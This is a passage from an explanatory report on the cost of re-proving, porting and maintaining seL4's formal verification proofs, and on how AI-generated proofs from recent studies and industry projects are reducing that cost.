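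How a change affects the kernel's invariants explains the time needed to re-prove it better than the size of the edits does. An optimisation that doesn't affect the invariants takes days. A feature that adds invariants requires new proofs about existing operations, and a change that makes an old invariant false also undermines the proofs that relied on it. The scheduler redesign fits this pattern, since it consisted of many small edits but took nearly as long to re-prove as the addition of reply capabilities.

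This evidence comes from only a handful of cases in one kernel, and Klein and colleagues did not publish how many invariants each change affected. They say the effort of re-proving depends on how much code changes, how many invariants the change affects and how localised it is, but they can't quantify that effort. Developers can use the pattern to recognise in advance which changes will take a lot of effort, but not to calculate how much.

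The cost of re-proof has remained difficult to predict. In a message to the seL4 mailing list, Gerwin Klein (2015) called forecasting it "a bit of a black art". He wrote that many cases were easy to predict, but that a change to something central could invalidate a lot of the proof. The team had not seen this very often, partly because it tried to choose changes that suited the way seL4 works. Its past costs may therefore understate what re-verification would cost a team that has to accept whatever changes its customers ask for.

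### Keeping code and proof together

After July 2009, the seL4 team had to keep the proof up to date as the kernel changed. It set up an automatic check of all the proofs that runs on every commit, much as other projects rerun their tests. The check identifies which parts of the proof a change has broken, but people still have to repair them.

The team also controlled which changes reached the verified kernel. Kernel developers generally tried out new features on an experimental branch. Moving a change to the main version meant the team had to re-verify it, so the developers discussed it with the verifiers first. By 2015, according to Klein, some features had been on the experimental branch for a while because they needed more work before anyone could verify them. Others went into the main version straight away. A customer who wanted a verified feature that was not already on the team's agenda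 had to pay for it.

Some optimisations were not worth the effort of re-proving the code. In 2014, seL4's fastest unverified message path took 188 processor cycles, 39 fewer than the verified one. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version. But the fast path changed often and depended on the processor model, and many of the optimisations brought only small gains.

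Verifying changes to seL4 took less effort than verifying the original kernel. Even the group of features that added more than a third to the prototype took only about a third of the effort already spent. Critics of verification had expected otherwise. In 1979, as Donaldson (2026) recounts, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that real programs keep changing, and that there was no reason to think a modified program would be any easier to verify than the original.

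Donaldson, a computer scientist at Imperial College London who moved from formal methods to randomised testing, objects that verification makes it harder to deliver small, independent changes quickly, as modern software teams like to do. The seL4 record supports this objection. A small edit may require a large change to the proof. A lemma about a low-level function may also turn out to need an extra condition, which the verifiers then have to carry through every theorem that depends on it.

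### Mixed-criticality scheduling

Among major seL4 features that have since been proved, support for mixed-criticality systems (MCS) had the longest publicly documented wait for its proof. In such a system, software that people's lives depend on shares a processor with less important programs, and it must get its share of processor time however those programs behave. seL4's MCS configuration provides this by letting system designers give threads limited time budgets.

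MCS combines the two expensive kinds of change. It is the kernel's largest new feature and involves wide-ranging changes to both the code and the interface, according to Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification. The kernel is also bigger, as Sillitoe (2026) gives just over 11,000 lines for the RISC-V version with MCS, compared with 8,700 for a kernel in an earlier timing analysis, though part of the difference may come from the change of processor.

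The MCS proof took years, partly for lack of money. In the comments under *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021), a post on microkerneldude, Heiser wrote that the verification was under way but not fully funded. The seL4 Foundation paid for the start of the proof that connects the design to the C code. Its undated notice *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation* reports that a member company then paid for the proof's framework, which sets out the theorems for about 500 C functions. The Foundation was still looking for money to complete the proof at that point.

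Proofcraft announced the finished functional correctness proof for RISC-V on 29 June 2026, about five years after Heiser's blog post. The delay is a poor measure of the labour involved, because work can stall without funding. In its announcement, Proofcraft mentioned "considerable effort" but gave no figure in person-years. The earlier cases suggest that the proof took more than two person-years, since MCS is a large addition and a fundamental change to existing scheduling, but this estimate is extrapolated from a smaller kernel.

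Until June 2026, developers had to choose between MCS's time guarantees and a kernel configuration with a functional correctness proof. When the RISC-V proof was complete, the proof for 64-bit Arm processors was still in progress. The Foundation has said that MCS will become seL4's default configuration once it is verified.

Waiting for the proof also meant running code with undiscovered bugs. The release notes for seL4 16.0.0 (July 2026) state that the MCS proofs uncovered some of the problems fixed in that version. The MCS fixes include adding missing information to fault reports and a missing queue check to the code for virtual machines on Arm.

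### The runtime domain scheduler

A more flexible domain scheduler and its proof reached users in less than seven months. A domain is a group of threads that the kernel runs for a set period, in a set order. The confidentiality proof relies on this fixed schedule, which prevents one domain's activity from affecting when another runs.

Until 2026, developers had to write the timetable in a C file and compile it into the kernel. They couldn't give a verified kernel binary a different timetable without invalidating the verification. An aircraft also couldn't use one timetable on the ground and another in flight.

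On 10 September 2025, Klein, Kolanski and Zupancic (2025), in *Runtime Domain Schedules*, proposed storing several timetables in one array. Each entry consists of a domain and a duration, and an entry of (0, 0) marks the end of a timetable. For example, the array might contain:

*(1, 50), (2, 20), (0, 0), (1, 5), (2, 5), (0, 0)*

If the start index is 0, the kernel runs domain 1 for 50 timer ticks and domain 2 for 20, then repeats. A program with the right capability can switch to the second timetable by setting the start index to 3. From then on, each domain runs for five ticks at a time.

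The proposal lists the invariants this design needs. The start index and the current position must stay within the usable part of the array, the entry at the start index must not be an end marker, and any entry with a duration of zero must name domain 0. All concern the array and its two indices, and the kernel can check them when a program changes an entry or switches timetables.

Klein, Kolanski and Zupancic chose this design partly for its "low proof impact". It doesn't change how the kernel treats domains while they run. The confidentiality proof already assumed that no program holds the capability to change domains, so it still applies to systems that delete this capability after setting up the timetable.

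They rejected several alternatives that would have affected more of the kernel. Using an empty timetable to mean "stay in the current domain" would have required the kernel to check for this every time it deducted time from a domain. A very long timetable entry has the same effect without the check. Applying changes to the current entry at once might have required a system call to switch domains immediately. Moving the scheduler out of the kernel would have invalidated the confidentiality theorem, with no obvious way to restate it.

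The feature appeared in seL4 15.0.0 on 31 March 2026, and Proofcraft announced the implementation and its proof on 1 June. Neither the release nor the announcement gives the effort in person-months. But the contrast with MCS supports the idea that re-proof effort depends more on how a change affects the kernel's invariants than on how useful or visible it is to users. The new scheduler removed a serious practical restriction, yet its designers kept the change out of most of the kernel.

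### Fewer bug fixes, slower features

Verification also removes some maintenance work. Klein and colleagues point out that developers no longer have to fix implementation bugs in verified code, which are otherwise a frequent reason for changing a kernel. They don't estimate how much labour this saves. A fair comparison would weigh the labour of re-proof against the labour of finding bugs in an ordinary kernel, fixing them and distributing the fixes.

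The saving applies only to the code and configurations that the proof covers. seL4's release notes show how much remains outside it:

- seL4 13.0.0 (2024) fixed a crash in an unverified Arm configuration for virtual machines on several cores.
- seL4 14.0.0 (2025) fixed a crash in unverified support for virtual machines on x86 processors. The bug had been present since version 4.0.0.
- seL4 16.0.0 fixed a flaw in the unverified 64-bit x86 version that let a malicious virtual machine and its monitor run their own code with full kernel privilege.

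Version 16.0.0 also fixed a crash that affected verified configurations for 32-bit Arm processors. The kernel could try to perform cache maintenance on a page that was no longer mapped. The proof assumes that cache operations work correctly, so it had not exposed the bug. Every earlier version contained it, although two standard frameworks for building seL4 systems do not give their components the capabilities needed to trigger it. The fix requires a check that the page is still mapped, so the verifiers probably had to update the proof too.

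Fixes in the next release, 17.0.0, concentrated on unverified configurations and on code outside the proof's scope in verified ones. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting some of the problems. Developers still have to fix bugs, but they can focus on the parts without proofs.

The work of re-proving a kernel can also delay features, leave them without a proof or keep them from being added at all. Klein and colleagues describe an improvement that seL4 went without. The kernel could respond to interrupts about ten times faster if it paused to check for them at more points during long operations. But each pause would leave an operation half finished and require extra invariants, most of them hard and expensive to prove. In 2014, the team accepted the slower response instead.

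Users who want a new kernel feature may have to rely on unverified code for years. seL4 had an experimental multicore version for x86 by 2014, but according to Heiser (2026), the proofs still cover only a single core. Proofcraft is extending them to a design that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core, which avoids proving that several cores can safely share one kernel's data.

Whether the savings on bug fixes outweigh the cost of re-proof therefore depends on which features a product needs. The maker of a device that can run on one core with the features already verified saves on bug fixes and may rarely have to pay for re-proof. The maker of a server that needs several cores has to wait for multicore verification, pay for it, or use a configuration in which bugs still occur.

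## What does it cost to port the proofs and keep them current?

Nobody has published the cost of porting seL4's proofs to another processor or of keeping them current for a year, but the dates and most of the sponsors are public. The newest port, to 64-bit Arm, took more than four years to cover functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Most of the other named sponsors are also government bodies, and they mainly pay for new proofs rather than upkeep.

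### Which parts depend on the processor

The original proof covered one processor architecture, one board and one core. seL4's code and specifications already separated virtual memory, which depends on the processor, from threads and messages, which mostly don't. But the proofs mixed the two, as Brecknell (2020) explains in *Adapting to demand*, and this became a problem when the team wanted to verify the kernel on more processors.

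Page tables cause most of the work. According to Brecknell, almost all the processor-specific proofs are about virtual memory, and every proof about virtual memory is processor-specific. On RISC-V, an open processor architecture, the tables have the same structure at every level, so one recursive function describes how to look up an address:

*Read the table's entry for the address. If it maps a page, stop. If it points to another table, repeat the lookup there. Otherwise the address has no mapping.*

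A proof about one level can then cover all of them by induction. On 32-bit Arm the structure is irregular, so each level needs its own proof. Brecknell hoped to extend the RISC-V approach to x86 and then to Arm by making the format of a table entry a parameter.

Processor architectures also differ in their registers. The specification for 64-bit Arm, for example, adds the floating-point unit's state to what the kernel saves for each thread, according to seL4's change log. Word size is awkward because it affects data structures in the otherwise generic part of the kernel. The machine model also has to change, and the proof about the compiled binary needs a formal description of the processor's instructions. For Arm, the team could use one that researchers at Cambridge had already written.

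Most of the reasoning about threads, messages and capabilities carries over. To reuse it, the developers rewrite a generic proof so that it states what it needs from the processor as an assumption:

- Generic proof: if the processor-specific functions satisfy A, theorem T holds.
- Port: this processor's functions satisfy A, so T holds for this processor.

seL4's *Architecture Split*, a guide for people who work on the proofs, gives an example from the code that turns free memory into kernel objects. The generic proof assumes that a function called clearMemoryVM does nothing in the model. For Arm, a one-line proof establishes this, and all the generic lemmas that rely on the assumption then hold for Arm too.

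The developers started this split during the proof for Arm's hypervisor extensions. McInerney (2024) reports in *seL4 verification* that by October 2024 they had finished it for the invariants of the abstract specification and were working on the refinement proofs. Starting with the invariants made sense because they had taken the most effort of any part of the original refinement proofs. But in July 2025, seL4's proof repository (2025) still had a separate folder of C proofs for each of five processor configurations.

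A port can therefore still begin as a copy of an existing one. According to seL4's change log (2022), Rafal Kolanski created the Haskell version of the 64-bit Arm kernel in April 2022 by copying the RISC-V files and changing only enough to make it compile.

### From 32-bit Arm to 64-bit Arm

The table shows when the team completed the main proofs for each version.

| Version | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality |
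|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 |
| 32-bit Arm, as a hypervisor | 2017 | no proof | no proof |
| 64-bit x86 | 2018 | no proof | no proof |
| 64-bit RISC-V | 2020 | July 2021 | December 2021 |
| 64-bit Arm | April 2024 | April 2025 | August 2026 |

The original proof was for Arm v6 processors. *seL4 in Australia* (Heiser, Klein and Andronick, 2020) calls the move to Arm v7 "a minor change". *seL4 verification roadmap* (Kolanski, Andronick and Klein, 2022) credits NICTA, the US Army, the US defence research agency DARPA, and AOARD, the US Air Force's research office for Asia, for the 32-bit Arm proofs.

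DARPA also sponsored the x86 proof. When Gerwin Klein announced it in July 2018, it did not yet cover the optimised message path, the processor's virtualisation features, the compiled binary or the security properties. *The seL4 verification project*, a later overview by Trustworthy Systems, still lists only functional correctness for x86. This fits the team's policy that new verified ports need a paying sponsor.

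HENSOLDT Cyber, a Munich start-up, sponsored the RISC-V port. It was developing a security chip to run seL4 in weapon systems, critical infrastructure and vehicles, according to Windeck's *Bavarian RISC-V Security Chip With seL4 Microkernel* (2020). Trustworthy Systems' *Proof that seL4 enforces confidentiality established for RISC-V* (2021) reports that the security proofs followed the correctness and binary proofs. An Australian Research Council grant paid for the confidentiality proof, and the seL4 Foundation names Ryan Barry as the proof's main author.

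In 2022, Kolanski and colleagues had funding to prove the invariants for the 64-bit Arm port, but not for the two refinement proofs or the security proofs. With the NCSC's continued support, Proofcraft completed all of these by 21 August 2026 and has started the system initialisation proof.

The confidentiality proof took 16 months after the integrity proof on 64-bit Arm, compared with about five on RISC-V. One reason is that the Arm proof had to cover virtual processors and floating-point units. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Barry explains that the kernel loads the contents of these objects into physical registers, where they may remain after it switches to another thread, while other kernel objects stay in memory. The verifiers therefore needed new techniques to show that the next program can't learn anything from leftover values. Differences in staffing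 may also have contributed to the longer time.

Forecasts for this port were fairly accurate. In 2023, Klein expected the functional correctness proof in March 2024, and Proofcraft announced it on 1 April. McInerney expected the integrity proof in the first quarter of 2025, and it came on 29 April. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* forecast the confidentiality proof for the second quarter of 2026, which was less than two months too early. These forecasts were for work already under way, but they suggest that porting a proof is easier to plan than re-proving the kernel after a fundamental change.

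The functional correctness proof for 64-bit Arm took two years from the first copied files, which means two person-years for each engineer who worked on it full time. The total labour is uncertain because nobody has published how many engineers did so, and Proofcraft had other projects at the same time. The port probably took less than the 11 person-years of the original refinement proofs, because the kernel's design and many of the invariants already existed.

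### New boards

Until recently, porting the proofs to a new board required a proof engineer, even if the board's processor was already verified. *Reducing the reliance on verification experts for seL4 proofs* (Klein, 2023) put the work at a few days to a few weeks. At that time, only 6 of the 32 boards seL4 supported had a verified configuration.

The specification contained fixed numbers for one board, such as the address where physical memory begins. A different address could break the proof even though the kernel worked just as well. Proofcraft made a separate copy of the proofs for each new board. Klein called maintaining these copies "boring and expensive". The updates were usually easy, but whenever a later change broke something, the engineers had to repair many copies.

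Proofcraft's solution is to prove the kernel correct for every suitable value at once. Instead of using one base address b, the theorem has conditions such as:

*If b is a multiple of 2ˣ, is greater than y and is smaller than z, the kernel matches its specification.*

The build system can then check these conditions without an expert. Someone still has to confirm that the values match the real board, and Klein expects this to be easier to do by testing.

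The share of Arm boards with verified configurations rose from 13% to 90% in about a year, according to Klein's abstract in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025). In the same period, developers added a new board "at zero verification cost". The Foundation's roadmap now lists verification support for all Arm boards.

"Zero" covers only that one board, not the work that made it possible. DARPA pays for that work through PROVERS, a programme to make formal verification usable by non-experts, and this part is due to finish in the third quarter of 2027. Options that select different code are harder to cover with a single proof than different addresses are. Klein had ideas for a proof that works with and without a floating-point unit, but said Kolanski had warned him not to promise it yet.

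### Several cores without sharing a kernel

Proofcraft is also trying to reuse the existing proofs on multicore processors. These proofs treat each run of kernel code as one indivisible step, which no longer works when other cores are active.

In Proofcraft's static multikernel design, each core runs its own copy of seL4. Lewis (2024), in *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, explains that the copies have separate memory and data structures and never interact. Programs on different cores communicate by sharing memory and sending each other interrupts. The verifiers still have to prove that the copies stay separate and that no copy depends on memory programs can change.

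Much of this work needs only the familiar sequential methods. By 2024, the team had verified the code changes, including a new call for sending interrupts between cores. The next steps are to list the conditions that keep the kernels separate, prove them, and adapt the specifications so that several copies of the kernel can run at different memory locations.

Full concurrency enters only at the end, in the functional correctness proof for the whole multikernel. The current framework describes a kernel function by the results and final states it can produce from a given starting state. The concurrent version also records a trace of what happens along the way:

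- Sequential: state → set of (result, state)
- Concurrent: state → set of (trace, (result, state))

The trace lets the verifiers account for interference from other cores. The multikernel therefore shrinks and postpones the concurrent proof but does not eliminate it. In return, users get stronger guarantees step by step instead of none until the whole proof is complete.

The team can't simply adopt the method used to verify the multicore kernel mC2, because its main technique does not directly extend to the more complex seL4, according to Heiser and colleagues. An earlier attempt, in 2013, used a formal argument to extend large parts of seL4's correctness proof to an experimental multicore version, but it did not lead to a verified multicore kernel.

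Speed is another reason to use separate kernels. In the 2026 summit abstracts, Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney reports that one shared kernel with a single lock can add around 50% overhead to critical seL4 operations, while the multikernel keeps the low overhead of a single core. But moving to a multikernel affects how developers move threads between cores and manage resources.

The verification is due in the third quarter of 2028. Proofcraft is working on it with Kry10, which builds an operating system on seL4. The Cyberagentur, a German government agency for cybersecurity research, pays for the work. None of the three has published an effort estimate.

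### Checking and repairing the proofs

*The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) reports that the team had more than a million lines of proof to maintain by 2022, about twice as many as in 2014. Part of the growth probably came from material the developers copied from one processor version to another.

Under the settings file for seL4's automatic checks, each proposed change to the proofs starts a run on Amazon's cloud for each of four processor configurations. In seL4's log of these runs (2025), one run from July 2025 took just over three hours and another took 16 minutes. In 2023, Klein put a single full check at more than six hours. Renting the computers should cost little compared with the salaries of the people who fix the problems the checks find.

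Kolanski and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a change to shared kernel code can require repairs in every verified configuration. Improvements to the proof framework were also hard to transfer to the separate branch for mixed-criticality scheduling without doing the work twice. Even a feature for one processor can affect the proofs for another. In July 2025, the developers updated several proofs for a new capability that lets programs send interrupts on Arm, and seL4's change log (2025) also lists an update to the RISC-V confidentiality proof for the same feature.

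Proof engineers can borrow some methods from software testing by treating lemmas as tests. But testers often choose which tests to run first by how many program statements each one executes, and *QED at Large* notes that this measure has no clear equivalent for lemmas.

New versions of the proof assistant create work even when the kernel stays the same. They can change library lemmas or the behaviour of automatic proof steps, so existing proof scripts may fail. The seL4 team adapted its proofs to Isabelle2020 in October 2020 and was making changes for Isabelle2021-1 in March 2022. It has not published how long these upgrades took. A team that postpones an upgrade goes without improvements to the tool and has more changes to adapt to later.

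Porting and maintaining the proofs requires people who know both the prover and the kernel. Klein described the shortage of such experts as a bottleneck, and one aim of the PROVERS work is to free them from routine maintenance. New experts are also hard to train. In the 2026 summit abstracts, Stuart Card of Critical Technologies, a company that promotes trusted computing, writes that there appear to be no curricula designed specifically to prepare students to work with formal methods. Proofcraft sells training, but neither it nor the Foundation has published how long a new engineer takes to become productive on seL4.

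### Who pays

Proofcraft, founded in April 2021, does most of the current work on the kernel proofs. UNSW Sydney contributes research, including continuing work to prove that seL4 can prevent timing leaks. The seL4 Foundation coordinates the project and pays for some of the missing proof work itself. It funded the start of the C proof for mixed-criticality scheduling, and it has funded Nick Spinale of Colias Group to extend the tools used for the proof about the compiled binary.

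The larger sponsors have their own uses for seL4 in mind. The NCSC began studying seL4 in 2016 and has since worked on products that use it. When it joined the Foundation in 2022, its technical director said the NCSC supported "the long-term stability of the seL4 microkernel ecosystem". DARPA's current programme includes a mission computer for military drones.

The Cyberagentur signed five contracts for formally verified technology in January 2025 (Cyberagentur, *A milestone for IT security in Germany*, 2025). Two of the projects include improvements to seL4 (seL4 Foundation, 2025). The agency's *Vertrauenswürdige Technische Wertschöpfungsketten* lists a separate three-year project on an embedded system that combines seL4 with RISC-V.

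Almost all of these commitments are for something new, such as a port, a feature or a tool. Routine repairs and prover upgrades seldom appear as separate items, so the project presumably covers much of their cost from other contracts or members' contributions. This has worked since 2009, but it makes upkeep depend on a steady supply of new projects.

### Proofs without upkeep

In 2014, Klein and colleagues wrote that the seL4 proof was the only one of its scale that had stayed current through almost a decade of changes. Research groups usually have less reason to maintain a proof once they have published it. For example, the CertiKOS proof files for one of the Yale group's papers require a 2014 release of Coq (8.4pl4) and a modified version of the CompCert compiler.

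The old theorem remains valid for the old code, and anyone who can install the right software can still check it in a few hours. But developers who want to change the kernel must either keep using the outdated prover or first update the proof, its libraries and the compiler. Yale may have a newer version that it has not published.

Some teams stop before completing a proof. In five person-years, the UCLA project of the 1970s finished 90% of its specification but only 20% of its implementation proofs. According to Klein and colleagues, Verisoft XT gave up trying to prove Microsoft's Hyper-V functionally correct and instead demonstrated some of the techniques on a small, idealised hypervisor.

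A finished proof can also become outdated without anyone noticing. The proof for the commercial kernel INTEGRITY-178B is about a handwritten model of the code, and reviewers linked the two by careful informal argument. Klein and colleagues warn that if the code changes, people may fail to update the model properly. seL4's automatic checks reduce this risk because they use the C code itself.

Even the seL4 team has not kept everything current. Its original analysis of the kernel's longest possible execution times applied to particular Arm v6 processors, and in 2026 Heiser's group was working to redo it for 64-bit RISC-V.

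### Estimating a year of upkeep

In 2015, Gerwin Klein described updating the proofs as "significant work" that the team could sustain. No one has published a more precise estimate, but the known costs of individual changes allow a rough calculation.

Suppose the developers make 20 small optimisations in a year. Verifiers needed two to three days to re-prove each such change in the original kernel, so 20 would take 40 to 60 days. Repeating all this work for five processor configurations would take 200 to 300 days, or roughly one person-year. The actual effort should be lower, because the verifiers repair shared proofs only once and can often copy a repair from one configuration to the next.

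Prover upgrades, build problems and training would add to this, and a single difficult feature, such as reply capabilities, could double it. Companies that use the standard kernel share these costs with the project's other sponsors. A company that makes its own changes to verified code has to pay for repairing the proofs itself, and may have to pay again whenever it adopts a new seL4 release.

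## How do AI-written proofs change the cost?

Proving seL4 correct took five times as much work as designing and coding it, even without counting the work on tools, and AI has greatly reduced the work of proving. In early 2026, small language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) could prove between half and three-quarters of the seL4 lemmas that researchers gave them. By the autumn, larger models were proving properties of whole compiled programs. People still have to decide what to prove, describe the hardware, and review both. Most of the evidence that AI reduces the work comes from programs that are easier to specify than a kernel.

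### The loop between model and checker

Language models often write proofs that look right but are wrong. This does little harm with a proof assistant, because a small program at its core, the checker, rejects any proof with an invalid step, and the model has to try again. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof scripts one of the best uses for language models.

Suppose the model has to prove that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. It splits the conclusion into two goals, Q and P, but then tries to prove Q from the fact that P is true. The checker rejects that step. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes a system built around this loop. The system gives the model the line where the proof failed, the error message and the goal that is still open. The model then corrects the step and submits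 the proof again.

The open goal matters most here, since a bare rejection would give the model very little information. Human verifiers work from the same information, but the loop can run day and night, and a failed attempt uses computing time instead of an expert's time.

### Proving seL4's own lemmas

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical seL4 lemma to show what the models have to do. The lemma states that if the kernel's memory contains no dangling pointers (references to things that no longer exist), it still contains none after the kernel swaps two capabilities. The verification of seL4 includes a great many lemmas like this, each showing that one operation preserves one invariant. The human proof has three steps: expanding the definition of the swap, applying a method the seL4 team wrote for reasoning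 about preconditions and postconditions, and closing the proof.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, two leading general-purpose models of late 2025, both failed to prove it. They misused the team's method and cited lemmas that don't exist, and several rounds of error messages did not help.

He and colleagues therefore trained much smaller models, with 1.7 or 7 billion parameters, on steps from existing seL4 proofs. Their system builds a proof one step at a time:

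1. The model reads the current goals and suggests several possible next steps.
2. Isabelle tries each one. If a step fails, a rule-based program tries to repair it, for example by replacing a lemma that doesn't exist with a similar one that does.
3. Two other tools look for counterexamples to the new goals, and the system drops any goal they show to be false.
4. The search continues from whichever position the model rates highest.

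If the search gets stuck, the system makes a last attempt with Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that looks for useful lemmas and tries to finish proofs automatically. The system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. An earlier team that trained two small models on the same material had proved only 88 of 1,077 theorems, or about 8%.

In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 200,000 proof steps, each with an explanation of what the step does to the open goals. The model writes a whole proof before Isabelle checks it, because repeated calls to Isabelle are slow on a project as big as seL4. It proved 341 of 660 seL4 theorems (51.67%). The best earlier result they cite is 27.06%, by GPT-4 on 340 theorems. The samples differ, so these percentages don't show how much better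 one method is than the other.

Models this small can run on a company's own computers, which matters to defence suppliers and others who can't send their code to an outside service. They should also cost little to run compared with an engineer's salary.

Both groups tested their systems on theorems that people had already proved, from a project whose proofs have been public for years. Zhang and colleagues kept the proofs of their 660 theorems out of the training data they built, but the general model they started from may have been trained on them.

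Success rates can also overstate the labour saved, because a theorem with a one-line proof counts as much as one whose proof takes a page. According to He and colleagues, nearly 40% of the theorems in one earlier seL4 benchmark need only a one-line proof. Effort on seL4 grew in proportion to lines of proof, so a system that proves three-quarters of the theorems may save much less than three-quarters of the work.

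He and colleagues also found that experts who worked with their system spent 71.1% less effort on writing proofs, on average. At that rate, seL4's 11 person-years would shrink to about three, but only if the verifiers had spent all that time writing proof steps for lemmas that were already correctly stated.

A benchmark made from the finished seL4 proof leaves out much of the work that went into the proof. Every theorem in the benchmark is known to be true, the invariants are in their final form, and the helper lemmas are already in place. The seL4 verifiers spent part of their time trying to prove statements that turned out to be false, finding out why, and then changing an invariant, the specification or the code.

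### Every lemma in the Iris core

In July 2026, Kan and colleagues reported on Aria, which uses a much larger model and gives it far more freedom. Aria passes each lemma to Claude Code, a coding agent that can read and edit files and that runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Neither the agent nor the model is specialised for proofs. The agent chooses its own approach to each proof and gets up to 30 retries.

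The main test used Iris, a framework in Rocq for proving that concurrent programs meet their specifications. Iris lets people reason about separate regions of memory independently, and other researchers have used it to verify file systems, hypervisors and parts of the Rust language. Iris proofs are hard because they have to account for every way threads can interleave. Kan and colleagues write that a single lemma can take an expert hours or days to prove.

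The researchers deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules, cut the agent off from the internet and the project's history, and asked it to prove the lemmas again. It proved every one without human intervention. It got 79.2% right on the first attempt, and the hardest needed 28 retries. The model worked for about 380 hours in total, a little over five minutes per lemma, and the longest proof took 4.7 hours.

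The model worked for 380 hours, or nine and a half 40-hour weeks, not counting the time Rocq spent checking the results. Kan and colleagues used a flat-rate subscription, which they say cost far less than paying per use would have, so other teams can't assume the same price.

| Study | Lemmas attempted | Proved | Did a public proof already exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 660 from seL4 | 51.67% | Yes |
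| He and colleagues | a benchmark from seL4 | up to 77.6% | Yes |
| Kan and colleagues, Iris core | 4,257 | all | Yes |
| Same, Rust libraries | 217 | all | Yes |
| Same, regular languages | 318 | all | Yes |
| Same, Lean version of Iris | 72 | all | Only for the Rocq version |

The 318 lemmas about regular languages come from a library on which earlier AI provers had managed about one in eight.

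Memory of the published proofs could have helped here too, although Kan and colleagues point out that Aria's proofs differ from the originals except in trivial one-line cases. The 72 Lean lemmas are better evidence because nobody had proved them in Lean before. Aria proved them in less than two hours and never needed more than one retry. But they restate mathematics that has a public proof in Rocq, so Aria may have recalled the argument and only translated it into Lean.

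Splitting proofs into smaller lemmas may also make AI proofs cheaper. The Lean lemmas divide the same material into 72 statements, compared with 49 in Rocq, and Aria proved 90.3% of the Lean statements on the first attempt, compared with 75.5% in Rocq. The change of prover may explain some of this difference, but a verification team that plans to use AI still has good reason to write many small lemmas.

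Aria is probably better evidence of what current models could do with seL4 than the two seL4 studies are, since it used a far stronger model and the Iris lemmas are at least as difficult as seL4's. But it shares their main limitation, because the agent received all the lemmas, correctly stated and in a workable order, after experts had spent more than a decade working out which ones Iris needs.

### From lemmas to whole projects

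Also in 2026, Dmitriy Traytel, a computer scientist who works on AI tools for Isabelle, asked Claude to formalise the main result of a recent paper in financial mathematics. He gave it only the final theorem and left it to find the lemmas. *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) reports that his prompts were mostly encouragement to keep going. After three weeks of nearly non-stop work on an ordinary subscription, Claude had a complete proof of over 100,000 lines.

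The seL4 team wrote about 15,000 lines of Isabelle per person-year, so Claude's 100,000 lines would have taken the team nearly seven person-years. That comparison overstates Claude's productivity, because a published paper had already supplied the argument and AI proofs tend to be wordy. But both proofs used Isabelle, and length alone is clearly no longer an obstacle.

#### No crashes in 123 libraries

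Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, to verify existing open-source software. The two companies started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests libraries by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. Each fuzz test has an entry point that passes the input to the library.

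These tests supplied the specifications. A fuzz test shows that none of the inputs tried so far caused a crash, and Claude had to prove that no input could. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorem for each of the 239 entry points has roughly this form:

*For every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.*

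The theorem is about RISC-V machine code running on a model of the processor and of Linux. It does not require the output to be correct, so a library that never crashed but decompressed every file into the wrong text would still satisfy it.

The proofs for all 123 libraries total about 180 million lines, around a hundred times as many as the whole seL4 project. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. At the seL4 team's pace, writing 180 million lines would have taken 12,000 person-years. The proof-to-code ratio is already a doubtful measure for human proofs, and it can't show how much labour went into these.

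The work still required human labour. Anthropic lists 15 authors, including several verification experts. They put their effort into a method they can reuse, so the labour per library should fall as they apply it to more libraries.

Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. In a separate experiment, it proved that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel follows its published standard. That result is closer to functional correctness, and the zlib code runs with full privilege.

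#### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind gave its agents a harder property to prove. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that AlphaProof Code verified the core cryptographic protections of Signal, an encrypted messaging app, down to the machine instructions. The Lean proof therefore covers the code as well as the protocol's design.

The agents worked on a small test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, which covers only part of Signal's library, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains. EconoTimes puts the proof at about 6.5 million lines, while Kohli and Chaudhuri put it at over three million in their summary.

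*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the work took four weeks. Human experts decided what to prove, and people had to review only about 1% of the codebase. But 1% of several million lines is still tens of thousands of lines, compared with 4,900 in seL4's abstract specification.

Both projects go well beyond the lemma benchmarks. Each loop in a program needs an invariant, and the models found most of these themselves. They also worked on code that its developers had written without proof in mind, whereas the seL4 team could change its code to suit the proof.

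### What a kernel would add

Size does not distinguish these programs from a kernel. seL4's 8,700 lines of C compile to some tens of thousands of instructions, not much more than the 18,000 in one of Anthropic's examples.

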